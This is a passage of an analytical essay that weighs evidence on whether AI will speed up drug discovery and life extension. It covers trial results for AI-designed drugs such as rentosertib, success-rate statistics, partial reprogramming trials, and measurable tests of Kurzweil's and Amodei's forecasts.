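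Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clearer case. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule, and took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for animal safety tests. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the trial was mainly meant to test safety and each dose group had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial.

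In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that, across the industry, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in completed phase 1 trials and 4 of 10 in completed phase 2 trials. If later drugs match those rates and do as well as ordinary drugs in later stages, about 18% of those that enter trials will win approval, compared with BIO's 7.9%. A company or a whole field would then need 12 independent candidates, rather than 28, for a 90% chance of at least one approval.

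That would be a large improvement, but the phase 2 figure is based on only ten results, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. BIO's figure for all drugs, 29%, is well within that range. Companies may also have started with well-understood targets, which are easier. The phase 1 results are better evidence, and they suggest that AI has helped chemists design safer molecules. They are weaker evidence on whether AI understands disease better than people do, because phase 1 mostly tests safety.

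Isomorphic has been slower than it hoped. Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, reports that the company was preparing for its first human trials in July 2025. In early 2026 it hoped to start them by the end of the year, and Stocktwits' *Google DeepMind Chief Eyes Radical AI-Powered Shift In Drug Discovery Speed* later reported that it had not yet begun. Delays of about a year are common in drug development, but this one still shows that a company with some of the best AI can't easily predict even when its first trial will start.

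### Reprogramming and gene editing

Partial reprogramming is one of the few approaches that aim to reverse ageing rather than slow it. Scientists briefly switch on genes that are active in embryos, hoping to make old cells work like young ones. If the genes stay on too long, the cells may lose their specialised function and form tumours. Sinclair's laboratory has used the method to restore some vision in mice.

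In early 2026 the FDA cleared a human trial of ER-100, a reprogramming treatment for diseases of the optic nerve, according to a physician's blog, *The 2026 Horizon of Life Extension and Mind Uploading* (Marks, 2026). The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can treat a small area and measure vision within months. Success would show that the method can repair some human cells, but not that it can safely treat a whole body. Human biologists developed the idea over many years, so a good result would bring LEV closer without showing that AI had done so.

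According to a September 2026 report by Mion, Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may provide a new way to edit genes. If so, it is the kind of discovery, like CRISPR, that Amodei expects AI to make much more common.

Even then, patients would probably have to wait a long time for a treatment. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at a place they chose, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Approval took 11 years even though CRISPR attracted enormous interest and money, which is close to the 11.5 years left after instant discovery in the calculation above.

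### Results that would favour each side

Several results in the next few years should shift opinion.

| What to watch | Result that favours the fast view | Result that favours the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials of AI-designed drugs | More than half succeed | About 30% succeed |
| Time from first human trial to approval | Several new drugs for chronic diseases take less than five years | The average stays near ten years |
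| Markers of ageing | A regulator accepts one as a surrogate endpoint by 2031 | Drugs change the markers without improving health |
| Simulated trials | Predictions published in advance match the results of real trials | Simulations match only trials whose results were already known |
| Partial reprogramming | A controlled trial restores vision, and no tumours follow | Patients don't benefit, or the treatment is unsafe |

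The phase 2 success rate is probably the most useful of these, because it measures whether AI can predict what works in people. With 100 results, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 30% one. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to decide beforehand which drugs count as AI-designed and compare them with other drugs for similar diseases.

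Kurzweil's forecast should be the easiest to check. If the yearly gain in life expectancy rose steadily from his figure of five months in 2026 to 12 months in 2032, it would be eight and a half months in 2029. National statistics can show whether the gain for whole populations is close to that. He expects the most health-conscious people to benefit first, so he could say that their gains don't show up in national averages, but researchers could look for unusually low death rates in that group.

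Amodei's original forecast is harder to test, because its period of five to ten years starts only when powerful AI exists. Disappointing trials in 2028 would not refute it if powerful AI had not arrived by then, but they would count against his November 2026 claim, which covers four named diseases and a period of less than a decade from that date.
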